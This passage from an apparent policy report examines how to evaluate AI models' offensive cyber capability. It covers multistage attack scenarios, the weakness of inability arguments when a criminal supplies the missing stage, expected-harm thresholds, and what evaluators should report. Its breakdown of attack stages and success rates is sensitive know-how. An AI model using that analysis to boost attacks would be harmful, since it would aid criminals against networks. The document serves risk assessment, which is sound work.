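| Product of the three skills | 41% | 52% | 1.28 |
| Multistage scenarios | 27% | 59% | 2.19 |

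Success on the scenarios more than doubled, while one would predict a gain of only 28% from the skill scores. One possible reason is that a long attack uses the same skill many times. If an attack has ten independent network steps, raising the success rate per step from 94% to 99% raises the completion rate from 54% to 90%. Separate skill tests are therefore least informative when models score close to 100%.

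Astra's 59% is also higher than its 52% score for evasion. It could not have exceeded 52% if every scenario had required evasion as hard as in the separate test and allowed only one attempt. Some scenarios probably required easier evasion or none, or allowed retries.

### The inability argument

Before models became this capable, developers usually argued that a model posed no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument.

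Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) made such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the easiest ways for a model to cause harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their main example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. Evaluators give the model one set of capture-the-flag tasks on finding flaws and another on exploiting them. The tasks are adequate if failing either set would show that this kind of attack is not a concern. Developers have to justify that condition with expert opinion or experiments.

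This is the weakest-link model, and it is sound for an agent working alone. If every route to the goal requires finding a new flaw and the agent can never find one, its skill at exploitation doesn't matter. But an agent with a low score may still succeed if it can try many times. An agent that finds a flaw in 2% of independent tries has a 64% chance of finding at least one in 50 tries.

The argument fails when a person or a purchased tool handles the stage the AI is weak at. Suppose an attack involves finding a flaw, exploiting it and spreading through the network, and an AI agent succeeds at these stages 2%, 90% and 50% of the time. Working alone, it succeeds in 0.9% of attacks. A criminal is equally good at spreading through the network but can exploit a flaw only 10% of the time. The criminal skips the first stage by using a published flaw against companies that haven't installed the update.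 Without AI, the criminal succeeds in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of attacks. With AI doing the exploitation, the figure is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. An evaluator who cleared the model because it rarely finds flaws would have cleared one that makes this criminal nine times as likely to succeed.

Goemans and colleagues also recommend testing people who have AI help, as well as agents working with some human oversight. This improves on testing the agent alone, but it would not reveal the problem if participants had to find the flaw themselves. Participants need access to whatever a real attacker could buy or download.

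A better inability argument would consider every route. Let bᵢ be the attacker's best chance of passing stage i by any available means, including AI, their own skill and purchases. For one attempt along one chosen route,

P(success) ≤ the highest value, over all routes, of the smallest bᵢ on that route

In the example, the limit is 2% for the agent alone and 50% for the criminal with a published flaw. Factors outside developers' control, such as a new criminal service or better attack software, could raise the limit without any change to the model, so an inability argument can stop being valid. Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep watching for new threats after release and revise the argument when they find them.

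### Thresholds stated as expected harm

Developers could instead limit the additional harm a model is expected to cause in a year, calculated from the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage. This would count small gains at many stages and also the number of attacks, which Goemans and colleagues admit their template leaves out. A model that doubled the number of attacks without making any of them more sophisticated would pass their test but could still exceed a harm limit.

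They object to numerical limits because nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. Connecting test scores to a precise figure would suggest more rigour than the methods have. The ransomware estimates by Murray and colleagues support this objection, because human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. If a limit were $200 million and the estimates ran from $50 million to $500 million, whether the model passed would depend on which experts were chosen.

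Developers would also have to choose which harms to count. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Murray and colleagues' baseline for ransomware against small firms is $102 million a year, so even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $10 billion. A model could therefore greatly increase the damage from this type of crime without causing severe harm by OpenAI's definition, though OpenAI says its other safety measures cover smaller harms.

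Expected harm also treats some different risks as equal. A 1% chance of a $100 billion blackout has the same expected cost, $1 billion, as 1,000 ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each. A government might reasonably worry more about the blackout, which could overwhelm its ability to respond. Google's phrase "at severe scale" suggests a similar concern, but its framework gives no figure for "severe".

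The choice of baseline can matter as much as the estimate. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it may consider what other public models can do. Suppose five models are available, and any one of them is enough to raise annual harm from $100 million to $200 million. Removing one would change nothing, so each company could say that its own model adds no harm, even though together the models add $100 million. Comparing a model with others already available helps show what one company would achieve by withholding its model, but a regulator also needs to know the total harm the models add.

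The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) allows both approaches. Its safety and security chapter lists offensive hacking among the risks that signatories must assess. They must model each risk using state-of-the-art methods and realistic scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of harm, either numerically or qualitatively. Signatories also define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code.

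The Code does not prescribe a rule for combining stages. One company could multiply the stages' probabilities while another looked for a single missing capability, and they could reach different conclusions about the same model. Requiring one rule now would probably be premature, but regulators could ask companies which rule they used and whether the rating would change under another.

Developers can also combine capability thresholds with harm estimates. A developer could use a harm estimate to find the abilities that matter most, then set a test score that triggers safeguards well before the pessimistic estimate reaches the limit. Repeating the test for each new model would be easier than redoing the whole estimate, but the developer would have to update the trigger as attackers' methods changed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said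 it would revise its own framework to reflect future models and the settings in which they work.

### What evaluators should report

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages and the likely impact, and to look for bottlenecks where AI could help. To quantify such a scenario, other researchers need to know how often attempts that reach each stage pass it, and they need results from runs that start partway through an attack. The hypothetical results below are for an AI agent that attacks the same 100 networks twice, first from outside and then with access supplied.

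| Starting point | Got in | Spread through the network | Copied the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Access supplied | 100 | 35 | 27 |

From outside, the agent completes 16% of attacks. The second row shows that a criminal who buys access would succeed 27% of the time. Of the 40 outside runs that get in, a higher share, 40%, go on to copy the data, because the networks the agent could enter on its own were also easier to spread through. Without the second set of runs, the report would use the 40% figure and overstate the risk from criminals who buy access.

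Reports should also give separate results for single and repeated attempts. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, so a model that has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would get full credit on about 67% of flaws. OpenAI's results for SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code, are more useful because they cover both one attempt and the best of four. For attack simulations, reports should also include how often failed attempts set off an alarm.

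The cost of each success should include the failed runs. If each of the 100 runs from outside costs $50, the 16 successes cost about $313 each. Reports should give working time as well as cost, and how much of that time was human work, because criminals' wages differ so much from researchers'.

Each result also applies to one type of attacker. An agent working alone, a novice with AI and an expert with AI may get stuck at different stages, and each human group needs its own control group. The report should list what each attacker could buy, which tools they had and whether the model's safeguards were on.

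Finally, evaluators should run the whole chain enough times to check any estimate built from its parts, and publish how far each run got. If the stage results predict a 30% success rate and the true rate is 10%, ten runs would still produce three or more successes about 7% of the time, which would appear to confirm the estimate. With 50 runs, the chance of 15 or more successes is below one in 1,000.
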